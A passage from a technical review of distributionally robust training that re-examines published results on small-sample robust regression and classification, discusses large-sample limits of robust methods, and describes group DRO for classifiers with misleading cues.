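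The aversion penalty for a source depends mainly on how many cases it has, so small hospitals get the most cautious models. For a hospital with no patients in the data, the variance formula gives a penalty of at least roughly V̄/(2β(α_s + 1)). This lower bound does not shrink as other hospitals contribute more patients, because a modeller cannot learn from their data how the new hospital will differ. Here α_s describes how much hospitals vary, and a modeller could estimate it by holding out one hospital at a time.

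## The Dirichlet process loss on diabetes, wine and liver data

In theory, any gain in steadiness should appear in small samples, so it is best tested with few training cases. Bariletto and Ho ran three simulations and three tests on real data. In all six, their robust method had an average loss at least as low as that of the alternatives, and the loss varied less from one training sample to the next. The improvement over unpenalised training is large, but it is much less clear that ambiguity aversion, which distinguishes the method from ridge regression, contributed to it.

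### Three simulations

In the first simulation, each case has 90 inputs, each with variance 1, and every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.3. The outcome is the sum of the first five inputs plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the other 85 are irrelevant. Bariletto and Ho drew 200 training samples of 100 cases and tested every trained model on 5,000 new cases.

Ordinary least squares does badly here because there are nearly as many inputs as cases. By the usual formula, its mean squared error averages 2.75, of which noise accounts for only 0.25. The researchers compared it with the neutral version of their criterion (ridge regression) at penalties from 0.01 to 0.10, and with the averse version at β = 1. Across these penalties, the averse version had the lowest average error and the least variability.

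The second simulation uses the same inputs to predict one of two classes, and the first five inputs determine the log-odds. The averse method again had a lower and less variable test loss than logistic regression with or without a squared penalty. Its coefficients were also closer to the true ones and smaller overall.

In the third test, ten numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, three outliers come from a distribution centred on 5, and the task is to recover the mean of the first distribution. The plain average of all 13 numbers has an expected value of 1.15, while the correct answer is 0. The averse estimates were closer to 0 than both the plain average and the neutral version.

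### Training on 20 or 30 cases

In the three real datasets, the models predict diabetes in 768 Native American women from eight measurements, the quality scores of 4,898 wines from eleven measurements, and the daily drinks of 345 people from five blood tests. Bariletto and Ho set aside 300 women, 300 wines and 200 people for training. They used cross-validation on these cases to choose the prior confidence α for their method and the strength of the L1 (lasso) penalty for its main competitor. They then divided the same cases into 15 batches of 20 women, 10 batches of 30 wines and 10 batches of 20 people, trained each method on every batch, and tested all the models on the cases outside the training set.

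The diabetes figures are log losses, and the wine and liver figures are squared errors. The standard deviation is taken over batches, so it measures variability across training samples. The researchers do not report spread across cases.

| Data | Result | Unpenalised | L1 penalty | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Average loss | 0.0142 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.0127 | 0.000062 | 0.000040 |
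| Wine | Average loss | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.0004 | 0.000080 | 0.000060 |
| Liver | Average loss | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.000067 |

Training with the Dirichlet process loss did not visibly raise the average loss on any of the three datasets. Compared with the L1 penalty, it lowered the standard deviation by 36% for diabetes, 25% for wine and about a third for liver. One training run took between 5 and 19 seconds, which is slow for a linear model trained on 20 or 30 cases.

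Unpenalised logistic regression does badly on the diabetes data because each training batch has only 20 women. Even if the diagnoses were random, a linear boundary in eight measurements could separate the two groups perfectly in about a third of such batches. When that happens, the training loss keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so the model becomes extremely confident, and each confident mistake on a new patient incurs a very large loss. Almost any penalty prevents this, so the informative comparison is with the L1 penalty.

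### What a constant prediction would score

The checks from here to the end of the discussion of causes are calculations from the published figures and settings, not results that Bariletto and Ho report.

The losses in the table are implausibly small if taken literally. A log loss of 0.0006 would mean that the model, trained on 20 women, typically gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 99.94%. A squared error of 0.0009 on standardised wine scores would mean that the model explained 99.9% of the variation in quality. The researchers do not mention the simulations' factor of 0.001 for the real data, but the figures make sense only if they used it there too.

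The robust method's average losses, multiplied by 1,000, are about 0.6 for diabetes, 0.9 for wine and 0.7 for liver. For comparison, a model that gives every woman a 50% chance of diabetes has a log loss of 0.69, and one that gives every woman the dataset's overall rate, about 35%, has a log loss of 0.65. The wine and liver outcomes are standardised, so predicting the average for every case gives a squared error of about 1.0.

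The L1-penalised diabetes models, with a loss of about 0.7, were therefore no better than a coin toss by this measure, and the robust models were only slightly better. On the wine data, both methods removed about a tenth of the error of a constant prediction. The liver result looks best, with about 30% of that error removed, but the test set has only 145 people, whose drinking may vary less than that of the full group.

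This matters for the claim about variability because, when the trained models are barely better than a constant prediction, a method can reduce variability simply by staying closer to that constant. That may well be right with 20 cases, but any sufficiently strong penalty would have the same effect.

### How much 10 or 15 batches can show

A standard deviation calculated from 10 or 15 numbers is quite uncertain. The usual way to compare two is the F-test, which uses the ratio of their variances. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, the ratio must exceed about 3.0 with 15 batches per method and about 4.0 with 10. The L1-penalised models' variance was 2.5 times that of the robust models for diabetes, 1.8 times for wine and roughly 2.3 times for liver, so none of the differences is significant at that level.

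The liver ratio is especially rough because the paper gives the L1 standard deviation only as 0.0001. It gives smaller values with more digits, so the true figure is probably between 0.00010 and 0.00015. The ratio could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1, and values in the upper part of that range would pass the test.

The F-test also assumes that the two sets of losses are independent, but both methods trained on the same batches, and a batch that leads to a high loss for one method probably does so for the other. A test that accounts for this pairing can detect smaller differences in variability. For diabetes, the difference would be significant under such a test if the correlation between the two methods' losses across batches were above about 0.63, which is quite possible. For wine, the correlation would have to exceed 0.93. The published averages and standard deviations are not enough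 to calculate these correlations.

The F-test also assumes normally distributed losses. Small training samples often produce a few very bad models, which give the losses a long upper tail. Large variance ratios then arise by chance more often than the test accounts for. The results agree in direction across all three datasets, which is some evidence for the effect, but the experiments share the same design and tuning procedure.

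The improvements in average loss are better supported than those in variability. If the rounded averages are close to the exact ones, the robust method's average loss is lower by about five standard errors for both diabetes and liver. Rounding adds some doubt, since the exact difference for diabetes could be anywhere between almost zero and 0.0002.

None of these figures include the variability that comes from choosing each method's settings. The researchers chose the settings once, using all 200 or 300 training cases, and kept them for every batch. Someone with only 20 patients would have to choose the settings from those 20, and the choice would change from sample to sample.

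### Was the aversion strong enough to matter?

As the previous section explained, the scaling of the loss makes the method almost neutral at β = 1. In the regression simulation, a model with all coefficients at zero has a mean squared error of 11.25, and even a distribution with that much error would get only 1.1% more weight than one on which the model made no errors. Running both versions through the same algorithm with the same random draws should give nearly identical results, so the reported differences between the averse version and ridge regression probably come from something else in the procedure.

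Bariletto and Ho give the value of β for the real data only in their code. If it was 1, as in the simulations, and the log loss has a variance of 0.3 from one woman to another, the variance formula gives an aversion penalty of about 0.00001 with 20 training cases and 50 cases per random distribution. The loss itself is about 0.6, and the improvement over the L1 penalty was about 0.1, ten thousand times the aversion penalty. Aversion could matter on these data only if β was thousands of times smaller than in the simulations.

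The outlier simulation gives the clearest evidence that something other than aversion causes the improvement, because aversion there pushes the estimate in the wrong direction, away from zero. The three outliers lie above the other numbers and have the largest losses, so a method that penalises uneven losses moves the estimate towards them. At β = 1 the shift is only about 0.001. The prior guess cannot explain the improvement either. The researchers centred it on 1.15, the average value of the sample mean with the outliers included, so it can make the estimate steadier but cannot bring it closer to zero.

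The training algorithm, however, starts at zero, which is also the correct answer. With the published step sizes, ten passes through the random distributions move the estimate only about 59% of the way from zero to its final value, and around 50 passes move it 97% of the way. The researchers chose the number of passes by checking whether the criterion had settled. After ten passes it is only about 4% above its lowest value, so it could easily look settled on a plot. Stopping then would give an average estimate of about 0.68 instead of 1.15, and the estimates would also vary less.

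### Other explanations for the gains

Stopping early could explain the regression simulation too. Gradient descent from zero quickly learns the combinations of inputs that the data determine well and learns the others slowly, so stopping early acts like an extra ridge penalty. By a standard approximation, that penalty is about 0.45 after 10 passes and about 0.07 after 100. Bariletto and Ho tested penalties from 0.01 to 0.10, so the stopping point could easily have had more influence than the penalty they chose. Stronger shrinkage would also explain why the averse method's coefficients were smaller in the classification simulation.

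In the classification simulation, the averse method and its competitor also used different penalties, which alone could produce a difference between them. The prior guess combines normally distributed inputs with labels decided by a fair coin. The risk under this guess rises with the square of the coefficients' size while they are small, at one-eighth of the rate of an ordinary squared penalty, but only in proportion to their size once they are large.

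The tests on real data compare something close to a ridge penalty with an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty works best when most inputs are irrelevant, but these datasets have five to eleven inputs that probably all carry a little information. Ridge regression is often the better choice for such data, and the tests do not include it.

The way the researchers chose the penalties may also have favoured their method. Ordinary cross-validation on the wine data would train on 270 wines at a time, but the final models trained on only 30. The robust method's penalty is α/n, so it becomes nine times as strong when the sample shrinks from 270 to 30. This is about right, because the best α for ridge regression does not depend on the sample size. The researchers fitted the lasso in scikit-learn, where the penalty does not change with the sample size, although the best value is roughly three times as large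 for 30 cases as for 270. With ordinary cross-validation, the lasso's penalty would therefore have been too weak and its results more variable.

Finally, scikit-learn estimates an intercept unless the user turns this off, but the formulas for the robust method do not include one. The correct intercept for standardised wine scores is almost zero, so a method that leaves it out avoids the error of estimating it. With 30 training cases, that error adds about 3% to the average loss and makes the loss more variable.

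Random resampling is a less likely cause. In the regression simulation, with 300 random distributions of 50 cases, each training case's total weight differs from its intended value by about 10%. This is more like slight noise in the data than a deliberate improvement, although the noise may interact with early stopping.

### Two related groups

The later paper by Bariletto and colleagues tests the version for several related sources of data. Its simulations use two groups of 100 cases with 95 inputs, of which five affect the outcome. The coefficients on those five inputs average 1 in both groups, but they typically differ by 0.37 in the most similar pair of groups and by 0.84 in the least similar.

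The hierarchical method had lower and less variable error than the single-source robust method, whether the latter pooled the groups or treated them separately. With absolute error as the loss, the hierarchical method's average error was no longer lower in some settings, but it still varied less. Because all these robust methods have the same aversion, the results are evidence for sharing information between groups, not for aversion. The researchers chose the settings using ten preliminary simulations, each with 10,000 extra test cases that a user with 200 cases would not have.

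They also ran three experiments on real data. Two predict diabetes from 20 health indicators in a survey of 253,680 people, with 50 training cases from each of two age groups. One uses logistic regression and the other a support vector machine with a smoothed loss. The third predicts the quality of red and white wines from 30 training cases of each, with a loss almost identical to the absolute error. In all three, β is 1. The next table gives the published average losses and standard deviations over ten batches, multiplied by 1,000 on the assumption that the factor of 0.001 applies here too. The last column gives the calculated loss of a model with every coefficient at zero. For wine, this calculation assumes that the quality scores are roughly normally distributed.

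| Data | Separate ordinary training | Pooled ordinary training | Hierarchical method | All coefficients zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic, age group 5 | 5.270 ± 1.734 | 1.058 ± 0.226 | 0.791 ± 0.049 | 0.693 |
| Diabetes, logistic, age group 8 | 4.285 ± 2.312 | 1.036 ± 0.248 | 0.744 ± 0.033 | 0.693 |
| Diabetes, vector machine, age group 9 | 5.173 ± 4.005 | 0.793 ± 0.485 | 0.520 ± 0.042 | 0.500 |
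| Diabetes, vector machine, age group 12 | 3.582 ± 4.515 | 0.699 ± 0.246 | 0.523 ± 0.014 | 0.500 |
| Red wine | 0.732 ± 0.093 | 0.687 ± 0.034 | 0.679 ± 0.018 | about 0.80 |
| White wine | 0.786 ± 0.040 | 0.743 ± 0.035 | 0.717 ± 0.023 | about 0.80 |

On the diabetes data, the variance was between 21 and about 300 times lower than with pooled ordinary training, a drop far too large to be due to chance. But in all four cases, a model that ignores its inputs would have had a lower average loss than the hierarchical method, and no variability.

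A missing intercept may be part of the reason. Without one, a logistic model with standardised inputs gives the average patient a 50% chance of diabetes, however rare the disease is. Such a model could still rank patients usefully by risk, but the researchers report only average losses, which don't show whether it does.

The ordinary models in these experiments are also weak baselines. The logistic models had a penalty of just 0.005, which the researchers added to keep the software stable, while the hierarchical method had three settings tuned on 500 patients from each group. A ridge model with a tuned penalty would have been a fairer comparison.

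The wine results are more persuasive about accuracy, because every method did better than a constant prediction and the hierarchical method did best. It beat pooled training by only 1% for red wine and 3% for white, however. Its variance was 3.6 and 2.3 times lower, respectively, again below the F-test's threshold of 4.0.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would start from ridge regression and change one thing at a time, using the same training batches throughout:

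1. Solve ridge regression exactly, with the penalty α/n.
2. Replace the sample and the prior guess with the random distributions, keep the method neutral, and again solve exactly. Any change is due to resampling.
3. Train the same neutral model by gradient descent, with the published starting point, step sizes and number of passes. Any change is due to stopping early.
4. Keep everything else fixed and lower β from infinity in stages. Any change is due to aversion.

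Either all the models should have an intercept or none should, and each method should be tuned on the same batch it is trained on. Comparing the models with a constant prediction and a tuned lasso would show whether they had learned anything useful.

β must be small enough to have an effect. With 20 training cases, a loss of about 0.6 and a variance of 0.3 across cases, aversion adds 5% to the loss when β is about 0.24 on the original scale. If the loss is multiplied by 0.001, β has to be 0.00024 instead of 1 to have the same relative effect.

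The experiment also needs more batches. Detecting a halving of the variance with 80% probability takes about 70 independent batches per method, or fewer with a paired test. The diabetes survey could supply 5,000 separate batches of 50 people. If the experiment also recorded the loss on each test case, it could measure the spread across cases, which the aversion penalty acts on most directly.

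## Why ordinary training is hard to beat with large samples

Robust training did best in small samples and in problems with many inputs. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) shows why its advantage fades elsewhere. For smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, robust training cannot improve on ordinary training in the large-sample limit if its robustness parameter shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The theorem covers the average excess risk (the trained model's risk minus the lowest possible risk) and its variability across training samples, but not the spread of losses across cases.

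### Shifting an estimated mean

In the earlier example, the model predicts the same number for every case and the loss is squared error. If outcomes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, ordinary training sets that number to the sample mean, which differs from μ by about σZ/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. The excess risk is the square of this difference, so n times the excess risk is about (σZ)².

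Suppose that robust training with parameter δ shifts the prediction by δb, where b depends on the problem but not on the sample. Then n times the excess risk becomes

(σZ + √n δb)² = (σZ)² + nδ²b² + 2√n δbσZ.

The term nδ²b² is a bias and always raises the average. The term 2√n δbσZ averages zero, because Z is as likely to be negative as positive, but it makes the excess risk more variable. Nothing on the right-hand side makes (σZ)² smaller. With σ = 1 and 100 training cases, the results are:

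| Shift δb | Average excess risk | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0141 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0143 |
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0245 |
| 0.5 | 0.2600 | 0.1010 |

### The general result

Lam compares whole distributions of excess risk by second-order stochastic dominance. One method dominates another if everyone who wants low excess risk, and who dislikes variability around a given average, prefers it or is indifferent. Equivalently, the worse method's excess risk has the same distribution as the better one's plus an amount that is never negative, plus noise that averages zero whatever value it is added to. For example, if the better method's excess risk is 1 or 3 with equal probability, adding 0.5 and then 1 or −1 on a coin toss gives four equally likely results: 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The worse method sometimes achieves 0.5, which the better one never does, but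 its average is higher and its results are more spread out.

The proof follows the same lines as the example. In a large sample, the ordinary parameters miss the best ones by about Y/√n, where Y is a normal vector with mean zero, and the robust parameters miss them by Y/√n + δb. Near its lowest point the risk is a quadratic bowl with a matrix of second derivatives H, so n times the robust model's excess risk is approximately

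½YᵀHY + ½nδ²bᵀHb + √n δbᵀHY.

The excess risk of ordinary training contains only the term ½YᵀHY. Robust training adds the bias term, which cannot be negative, and the last term, which changes sign when Y does. Since ½YᵀHY stays the same when Y changes sign, the last term is noise that averages to zero at every level of ordinary excess risk. Robust training can also change how much the parameters fluctuate, but only by a fraction proportional to δ.

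The outcome depends on how fast the shift shrinks compared with 1/√n. The Dirichlet process loss with fixed α and β causes a shift of order 1/n, so its excess risk matches that of ordinary training in large samples. A chi-square ball of radius ρ/n causes a shift of order 1/√n, which raises the excess risk by a roughly constant factor. If a Wasserstein ball has to contain the true distribution of ten-dimensional data, its radius shrinks only as n^(−1/10), so the bias eventually becomes much larger than the other sources of error. Lam proves versions of the theorem for penalised training, f-divergence and Wasserstein sets, and Bayesian averages with a penalty.

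### The variability that Lam leaves out

Gotoh and colleagues found that a little robustness greatly reduces variance and hardly affects the average, which is compatible with Lam's result. Gotoh and colleagues' formula has the average loss rising by ½Kδ², where K = bᵀHb. This is exactly Lam's bias term. The reduction in variance is in the spread across cases, which excess risk does not include.

Lam argues that the spread of losses across cases matters little when people use a model many times. In the earlier complication example, the average loss over 10,000 patients has a standard deviation of 0.0024 with the ordinary prediction of 0.20 and 0.0020 with the robust prediction of 0.25. The robust prediction therefore lowers the standard deviation by 0.0004 but raises the average loss by 0.0025. For a single patient, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.20 for the same increase in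 average loss, which may be worthwhile. Lam thinks anyone who cares about this spread should build the aversion to it into the loss itself, as the exponential utility does in the portfolio problem.

### Ridge regression and the James–Stein estimator

Well-chosen shrinkage lowers average error at any sample size. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes only the limit of large samples, because the relative gain falls to zero as the sample grows. For example, when the true mean and the variance are both 1, the best factor by which to multiply the sample mean is n/(n + 1), which lowers the average excess risk from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). That is a 17% reduction with five cases but only 1% with a hundred.

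Lam adds that the variability of the excess risk outweighs even this small gain. Shrinkage changes the result on any one sample by much more than the average gain. With 100 cases, it helps only when the sample mean is too high, which happens in about 48% of samples. But these changes largely cancel out across samples, and the standard deviation of the excess risk also falls slightly, from 0.01414 to 0.01400. The gain is therefore real in this example, though too small to matter.

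Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, call such gains second-order because they reduce the part of the excess risk that shrinks as 1/n² and leave the 1/n part unchanged. The occasional improvements in average loss that Gotoh and colleagues found are second-order. In their formula, ½Kδ² + aδ/n, the best δ is −a/(Kn), which lowers the risk by a²/(2Kn²). Lam and Wang also describe the gains in Gotoh and colleagues' follow-up, *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021), as higher-order.

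The James–Stein estimator lowers the total average error for three or more means, whatever their true values. For d means, it multiplies all the sample means by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/(nS), where S is the sum of their squares. With ten means all equal to 1 and σ = 1, it lowers the total error by about 11% with five cases per mean and by 0.6% with a hundred. But if all ten means are exactly zero, it lowers the error by 80% at every sample size. S then falls along with the noise, so the amount of shrinkage does not decrease as the sample grows, and the smooth approximation behind Lam's theorem fails.

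The lasso penalty has a similar effect. Its slope jumps where a coefficient is zero, and shrinkage of order 1/√n removes most of the noise in the estimated coefficient of an irrelevant input, however large the sample. This gain occurs even with only one parameter. When the input matters, the same shrinkage makes the estimate worse, as expected from the theorem.

### Small samples, many parameters and kinks

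The theorem does not specify how large a sample must be, and the size needed depends on the number of parameters. In linear regression with d inputs and noise variance σ², the large-sample formula for the average excess risk is dσ²/n. This formula gives 0.225 for the earlier simulation with 90 inputs and 100 training cases, but the true figure is 2.5. The two nearly agree only with thousands of cases. The theorem therefore has little bearing on that simulation, or on the small-batch results for diabetes, wine and liver data.

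Lam lists small samples as an exception and cites operational statistics, which searches a wider class of rules for a better one. In some inventory problems where demand has a known form, this approach beats the simple rules at every sample size and every parameter value. Its advantage again shrinks as data accumulate.

*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) finds that, in a retail inventory problem, a robust model using only a few summary statistics of demand earned the highest profit with few observations, but ordinary training and a Wasserstein model overtook it as the sample grew. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) likewise finds sets of this kind most useful when there are few data. In the inventory study, the Wasserstein model also beat ordinary training at every sample size tested. This does not establish the study's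 broader conclusion that the Wasserstein model is strictly superior, because the difference could still disappear in the limit of large samples.

Losses with kinks can be another exception. In Duchi and Namkoong's median example, using a chi-square ball made the excess risk shrink faster. But averaging over a continuous distribution usually smooths the risk, so a kink in the loss on each case is not enough to produce this effect.

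The theorem also assumes that the model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. If the complication rate is 20% in the training data and 25% at a new hospital, the ordinary prediction of 0.20 has an excess risk of 0.0025 at the new hospital, however large the training sample, while a robust prediction of 0.25 has none. At a hospital with a rate of 15%, though, the robust prediction has an excess risk of 0.01, compared with 0.0025 for the ordinary one. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* recommends a radius large enough to outweigh sampling error only when the modeller expects conditions to differ from the data by more than ordinary statistical noise. Blanchet and colleagues also accept that DRO may have a higher large-sample error, and note that it can be used to protect subpopulations from large errors.

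### Using knowledge that the sample lacks

A modeller who knows the form of the data distribution can beat ordinary training even in large samples. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, when the assumed family of distributions is correct, the best large-sample method is to fit that family and then choose the optimal decision under the fitted distribution. For example, if the loss is absolute error, the best prediction is the median, and ordinary training predicts the sample median. Someone who knows that outcomes are normal can predict the sample mean instead, which lowers the excess risk by 36%.

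If the assumption is wrong, adding data does not remove the error it causes. When outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.69, but the normal model predicts about 1. Its excess risk never falls below 0.04, whereas ordinary training has an excess risk of about 0.005 with 100 cases, which keeps falling as the sample grows.

Lam and Wang ask when robust training can exploit such knowledge. Without assuming that the robustness parameter shrinks, they find that a lasting gain requires three things. The adjustment to the ordinary estimate must average zero at the best model, correlate with the ordinary estimate's error, and stay roughly constant in strength as data accumulate. Most recommendations in the literature fail the last condition because they make the parameter shrink.

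In simulation, this principle is known as control variates. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average length of stay from a sample and knows the average age of all its patients. If the sampled patients are older than average and older patients stay longer, the hospital can lower its estimate accordingly. With a correlation of 0.6 between age and length of stay, the best adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate by 36%. If the hospital's figure for the average age is wrong, however, the adjustment introduces a bias that more data cannot remove.

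For chi-square balls, the relevant knowledge is that the noise in a regression is symmetric, because a fixed radius then causes no bias. Lam and Wang work out for which kinds of noise a fixed radius improves the estimates. They also allow a negative radius, which means taking the best case over the ball instead of the worst. The signs in their formulas show which direction helps:

| Noise | Squared error | Absolute error |
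|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Caution | Caution |
| Normal | Neither | Caution |
| Student's t, more than 4 degrees of freedom | Optimism | Caution |
| Laplace | Optimism | Neither |
| Exponential, shifted to mean zero | Neither | Neither |

With squared error, training against a set of plausible distributions helps only if extreme errors are rarer than under a normal distribution. The Laplace and t distributions produce more extreme errors than the normal, so giving those errors extra weight makes the estimate noisier. Because the exponential distribution is not symmetric, any fixed radius for the set of distributions adds bias.

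When the loss is absolute error and the noise is normal, robust training with a radius of ε = 0.29 weights each case in proportion to the size of its error. With these weights, positive and negative errors balance at the sample mean, so robust training achieves the full 36% improvement over the sample median. The gain comes from making up for a loss that doesn't suit the noise, since someone who knew the noise was normal could have got the same estimate by using squared error from the start.

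### Bounds on the true risk

Another defence of DRO rests on generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's risk on new data can exceed its risk on the training data. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, point out that if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, a model's worst-case risk is an upper bound on its true risk, so minimising the worst-case risk also limits the true risk. They use this to explain why robust, Bayesian and penalised methods all tend to do well on new data. They warn that the bound becomes loose when the set is too large.

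Lam replies that a valid bound does not make the model better. In the one-number example with five cases, multiplying the average training loss of 0.80 by 1.5 gives the average true risk of 1.20 but doesn't change the prediction. Kuhn and colleagues accordingly treat excess risk as a separate criterion from out-of-sample disappointment, which occurs when the true risk is higher than the estimate. Lam and Wang cite two results from 2020 showing that some forms of DRO achieve the best possible trade-off between the two. Lam accepts that a reliable upper estimate is useful when the stakes are high, such as when a firm must set aside enough money to cover its losses.

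Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, blend trust in the sample with caution by minimising

(1 − w) × average loss on the sample + w × worst-case risk,

where w lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary training's minimum score underestimates the lowest possible risk, which is 1 in the same example. If the fully robust score is at least 1 on average, some w makes the blended score exactly right on average. The average score rises with w along a concave curve, steeply at first, so if the fully robust score averaged 1.80, the right w would be 0.2 or less. The blended score may vary more across samples than the ordinary one, but Tsang and Shehadeh show that any increase in its standard deviation is at most roughly proportional to w when w is small.

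These results are about the score, not the model's excess risk. When there is a single best model, the w that removes the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n. In smooth problems the shift in the parameters then shrinks just as fast, so by Lam's theorem the blended model has the same large-sample excess risk as the ordinary one. The corrected score estimates the lowest possible risk, which is still lower than the trained model's risk.

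## Image and text classifiers with known groups

Lam's theorem concerns average loss on new cases from the training distribution, but many classifiers that are accurate overall fail on a small group of cases, which matters more if that group becomes common. Robust training over a ball of reweightings can leave such a classifier unchanged. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the worst-case error over the ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. When a large neural network fits every training case, its training losses are all near zero, so reweighting them has little effect. The standard method, group DRO, therefore reweights whole groups that the modeller names in advance. It works well only with early stopping or unusually strong regularisation.

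### A score of right or wrong

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies f-divergence balls when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate p. The most damaging reweighting can give all the wrong cases one weight and all the right cases another. This is because f is convex, so replacing unequal weights within either group by their average keeps the group's total weight the same and cannot increase the divergence. The worst case therefore raises the combined weight of the wrong cases from p to a larger share that depends only on p and the radius ε.

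A chi-square ball with ε = 0.1 can raise the weight of a classifier's errors from 10% to 23.4%, or from 20% to 37.9%. For the classifier that starts at 20%, reaching 23.4% uses only about 4% of the allowed divergence, so the weight can rise further. The same argument shows that, for any two error rates, the classifier with more errors has the higher worst-case error, unless the ball is large enough to put all the weight on errors for both classifiers, in which case both have a worst-case error of 100%.

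This ordering doesn't depend on where the errors fall. Suppose a small hospital has 10% of all patients. One classifier gets every patient there wrong and everyone else right, while another gets 11% of the patients wrong at every hospital. Their worst-case errors are 23.4% and 25.0%, so robust training would select the first. If all patients at the same hospital must have the same weight, the first classifier's worst case is still 23.4%, but the second's is only 11%, because its error rate is the same at every hospital.

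### What a smooth loss changes

In practice, people train classifiers with a smooth loss such as the log loss, and robust training then does change the model. But Hu and colleagues show that the robust solution also solves an ordinary training problem with a loss that grows faster as predictions get worse. With the relative-entropy penalty and δ = 1, for example, minimizing the robust score is the same as minimizing the mean of exp(ℓᵢ). The log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive for a correct answer and large for a confident one, so exp(ℓᵢ) = 1 + e^(−m). Robust training is then the same as ordinary training with the loss e^(−m).

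A steeper loss usually makes predictions less confident without changing the predicted class. In the earlier complication example, raising δ from 0 to 4.9 moved the predicted probability from 0.20 to 0.40. As δ grows, the prediction approaches 0.50 but never passes it, so a classifier that warns of a complication only when the probability exceeds 0.50 never gives a warning. Hu and colleagues prove that, for common losses and a model flexible enough to represent any function, robust training still has a solution that always picks the class that is more likely under the training distribution.

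A linear classifier is not very flexible, so a steeper loss can move its boundary, which is how Duchi and Namkoong's classifiers could improve on rare proteins and documents. But a steeper loss also gives outliers more influence, and Hu and colleagues got less favourable results. They trained linear classifiers on 50 random splits of each dataset, using a relative-entropy ball with a radius of 0.5. One version reweighted individual cases and another reweighted whole classes. The table gives percentages with standard deviations over the splits, and the worst case is over changes in how common each class is.

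| Data | Result | Ordinary | Cases reweighted | Classes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Error rate | 15.3 ± 0.2 | 15.4 ± 0.2 | 18.7 ± 0.2 |
| | Worst-case error | 30.4 ± 0.4 | 30.4 ± 0.5 | 19.1 ± 0.3 |
| Letters | Error rate | 14.3 ± 0.5 | 15.2 ± 0.6 | 19.3 ± 0.8 |
| | Worst-case error | 36.6 ± 1.5 | 34.7 ± 1.7 | 22.5 ± 1.0 |
| Digits | Error rate | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 11.5 ± 0.1 | 12.7 ± 0.1 |
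| | Worst-case error | 14.4 ± 0.2 | 15.9 ± 0.2 | 13.8 ± 0.2 |

Reweighting cases gave a higher error rate than ordinary training on all eight datasets in this comparison. On the blood data it also raised the standard deviation of the worst-case error from 2.4 to 10.6 points. Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets, usually while clearly raising the ordinary error.

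### A network with no loss left to reweight

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested robust training on three tasks where a misleading cue predicts the label for most training cases.

| Data | Task | Misleading cue | Training cases | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background of water or land | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
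| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Sex of the person | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation |

Each combination of label and cue is a group. The researchers made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds, so that 95% of the training birds have a background that matches their habitat. They used ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both already trained on other data.

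After ordinary training, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training cases correctly even in their worst group. On new cases, worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% for Waterbirds, 41.1% for CelebA and 65.7% for MultiNLI. A network that memorises the small groups has almost no training loss in any group, so its worst-case loss is also almost zero and robust training has almost nothing to improve.

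Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a stronger result for linear models with more parameters than training cases. When such a model is trained by gradient descent on squared error, reweighting the cases does not change the solution it reaches. Suppose there are two training cases, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and outputs 4 and 5. Many sets of coefficients fit both exactly, including (4, 0, 5) and (0, 4, 1). But each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each case's inputs to the coefficients, so training that starts at zero can reach only combinations of the two input vectors. The only combination that fits both cases is (1, 3, 2). Giving one case ten times the weight changes the steps along the way, but training still ends at (1, 3, 2).

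With the log loss, the coefficients grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the boundary with the widest margin around the training cases, again whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-error result to very wide neural networks. They also show that a small penalty on the parameters does not help, because if the penalised network can still bring its training loss close to zero, its predictions stay close to those of ordinary training. In a demonstration with six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but different models with a penalty of 10. These results assume that training continues indefinitely, so they do not cover early stopping.

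### How group DRO works

Group DRO minimises the highest risk of any group. The risk under a mixture of groups is a weighted average of their risks, so no mixture is worse than the worst single group. Training keeps a weight q_g for each group, starting with equal weights, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(ηR_g), where R_g is the group's current average training loss and η is a step size. Divide by the total so that the weights add up to one.
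2. Change θ by −s times the sum over groups of q_g × (gradient of R_g), where s is the learning rate.

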